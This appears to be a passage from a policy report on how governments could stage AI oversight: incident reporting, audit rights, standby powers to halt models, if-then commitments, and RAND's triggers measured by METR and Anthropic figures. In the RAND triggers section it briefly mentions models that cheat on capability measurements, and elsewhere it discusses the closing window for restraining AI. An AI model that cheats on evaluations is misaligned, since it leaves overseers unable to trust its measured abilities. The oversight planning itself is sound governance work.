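A pathway for AI could start with incident reports, which are enough while officials can still repair the damage after reading them. If AI systems began causing serious harm before reports could arrive, the government would need inspectors inside the companies, and after that perhaps a power to halt development. Planning the whole pathway can also reveal steps that would block later ones. For instance, a government that bought all its AI from one supplier might later struggle to check that supplier's work with an independent model.

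Developers already use their own thresholds, but these mostly govern what one company does with one model. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that developers' safety policies control release decisions well but adapt poorly to wider changes, because they lack external signposts and next steps that several organisations have agreed on.

### If-then commitments for states

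In 2024 Karnofsky, who had earlier proposed nearcasting, argued for if-then commitments on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer will strengthen security, control deployment and monitor use in real time. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, such a commitment requires little beyond testing unless the condition is met, so people who doubt it will be met can still accept the commitment.

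Mengesha and colleagues want governments to be able to harmonise, verify and enforce these promises. Governments can also make such promises themselves. For example, American law automatically extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes a set level. This works because officials regularly publish the unemployment rate, the law specifies the response and an existing agency can make the payments. A commitment on AI would need equivalents of all three.

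Some countries could attach AI conditions to existing emergency laws. China's Emergency Response Law already covers prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) examines how developers' safety policies could complement that system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty between states. A treaty would be harder to operate than a national law because rival governments would have to agree that the condition had been met, and one of them might have a strong reason to deny it.

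Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that automatically trigger a strategic response. AI systems have passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, such as passing professional examinations, without any dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what it means to cross them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

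This is a good argument against shutting down data centres over one test score, but a weaker one against small, reversible steps, such as sending inspectors or recalling a committee within 14 days. Without any automatic step, officials can keep debating a signpost until the warning time has run out.

### Two triggers from RAND

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reassessing plans that assume AI will take longer to arrive. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

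METR is the obvious organisation to measure the software trigger. In the spring it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, five times as long. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would go from 16 hours to 80 in about nine months, which would put the trigger around the end of 2026. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the trigger would come in the summer of 2027.

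A sceptic could use Naam's figures for real work to reach a very different date. In October, OpenAI's models completed tasks of about 16 minutes with 80 per cent success. Even if that length doubled every four months, they would not reach 80 hours until about the middle of 2029, and Naam found slower progress than that. The trigger doesn't specify the success rate, the kind of project or how to treat a model that cheats, so two honest analysts could disagree by years about when it was met.

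Only developers have the records needed to measure the research trigger. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would pass 50 per cent around February 2027. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and METR found that its researchers still worked with the models mainly as assistants. Someone could accept these figures and still deny that AI had "substantially automated" the work it led. The trigger's wording also leaves unclear whether automation at one company would be enough to meet it.

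A bigger problem is that this trigger gives almost no warning of a scenario that begins with the automation of most AI research, which is itself a common marker of transformative AI. A threshold of 25 per cent would have given about six months' warning at Anthropic's recent pace, less than any lead time in the earlier table. By its own rating, Anthropic has already passed that threshold.

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect measures and checking them often, because annual assessments would be too slow if AI advanced quickly. To use the research trigger, governments would first need a legal right to see developers' records. METR saw Anthropic's records by invitation, and a signpost is of little use if the company being monitored can withdraw access.

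### What later AI might do better

A serious argument for leaving many institutional questions until later is that researchers have more questions than they can study, and future AI may be able to do far more research than people can now. If AI does 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, a paper written today will add very little. On this view, people should concentrate on decisions that must be made before such AI is available. For example, they should work now on who can inspect a developer next year, and leave the detailed law of a world shared with superintelligent AI until later.

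One reply is that the help may not come in time. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will make today's work on a question redundant, the expected value of that work falls by about half. A question that is otherwise three times as important as its rivals should still come first in that case, but not if the chance is 90 per cent. The prospect of later help from AI is therefore a reason to give a question less attention, but not always a reason to drop it.

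People disagree about how often a 90 per cent estimate is justified. Those who favour deferral think that strategic advice is an obvious use for AI, and that AI will probably get better at it before the most radical changes happen. Sceptics answer that governments may not get access to the best systems, or that AI may learn engineering long before it can judge institutions. METR's finding that current models do poorly on tasks that call for judgement gives the sceptics some support.

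Better advice would not speed up everything. An AI system might draft an excellent treaty in an hour, but legislatures would still have to ratify it and inspectors would have to earn the trust of both sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that some solutions are available only while nobody knows who will gain power from advanced AI. Countries might agree to share the benefits of advanced AI while each fears losing the race, but a country that had already won would have much less reason to agree.

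Some options may also disappear without a clear signpost. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyses how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as powerful hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when the point of no return is near, so he recommends acting early to keep the option of restraint. He expects the drawbacks today to be relatively small, but that depends on what governments build, since a record of AI chips' locations is less open to abuse than a permanent power to switch the chips off.

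Governments can also improve their chances of getting useful help from AI. GovAI recommends finding safe ways to use AI in policymaking and buying tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government. A legislature that wants AI advice during a crisis will need secure access and trained staff beforehand, so even leaving a decision until later requires some preparation now.

### Waiting for a crisis

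Governments may know which institutions to build but lack the political support to build them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the think tank Chatham House, argues that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of private companies make binding cooperation nearly impossible at present. A crisis could change this by making the harm from inaction too great to accept and temporarily weakening those who can block reform.

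The Chernobyl disaster is one of their examples. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell other countries until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it took effect the following month. Creating the IAEA had taken nearly 44 months, but by 1986 it already existed and could host the negotiations. Chatham House writes that crises speed up the use of such mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch".

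Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend preparing treaties in modules, with agreed red lines, and giving AI safety institutes formal roles in a crisis. They also want private channels between rival governments, as did participants in RAND's exercises. They warn that the opportunity closes as attention moves elsewhere and established interests regain influence. If public attention lasts a year, supporters of an institution that takes 30 months to build may lose their majority before it opens.

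A plan that relies on a crisis has other weaknesses. The crisis could come after the point of no return, or people might gradually lose influence over institutions without a crisis ever occurring. People may also prepare too narrowly for a repeat of the last crisis, as American planners arguably did after September 2001. Concentrating authority lets a government act quickly, but it also gives a leader who wants to remove checks on power a chance to do so.

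The AI incidents of 2026 were too small to test how governments would respond to a catastrophe, but they show that a smaller shock may lead to little change. By early December, the American shutdown bill and Australia's reporting law were still proposals.

### A possible timetable

The lead times below are rough illustrations rather than estimates for a particular country.

| Change | Lead time | What to do now | What to leave |
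|---|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock contact point for AI warnings | Weeks | All of it | Nothing |
| Duty to report AI misbehaviour, with a right to audit developers | One to two years | Pass the law and recruit staff | Detailed thresholds, until reports show which ones work |
| Power to halt a model in internal use | One to three years | Draft the law, its limits and a route for appeal; pass it on standby | Activation, until a signpost and a review |
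| Support for workers displaced by AI | Years to build, weeks to pay | Build the payment system and set aside money | Larger payments, until jobs or wages fall |
| Verification between the United States and China | Several years | Develop the technology and open a private channel | Final terms, until both governments will negotiate |
| Legal status of superintelligent AI | Unknown | A small amount of research | Most of the design |

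The support for workers follows Sarma and colleagues' distinction between setting up programmes and funding them. Governments can wait for measurable effects on employment before they spend most of the money, but retraining programmes and portable benefits take years of legislation and administration to set up. A government that started only when unemployment rose would leave people unprotected while it built them.

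If a legislature has time to pass only one measure, it should choose the reporting and audit law over the power to halt a model. The law would not stop a dangerous project by itself, but without it officials might never learn that the signpost for using the halting power had appeared.
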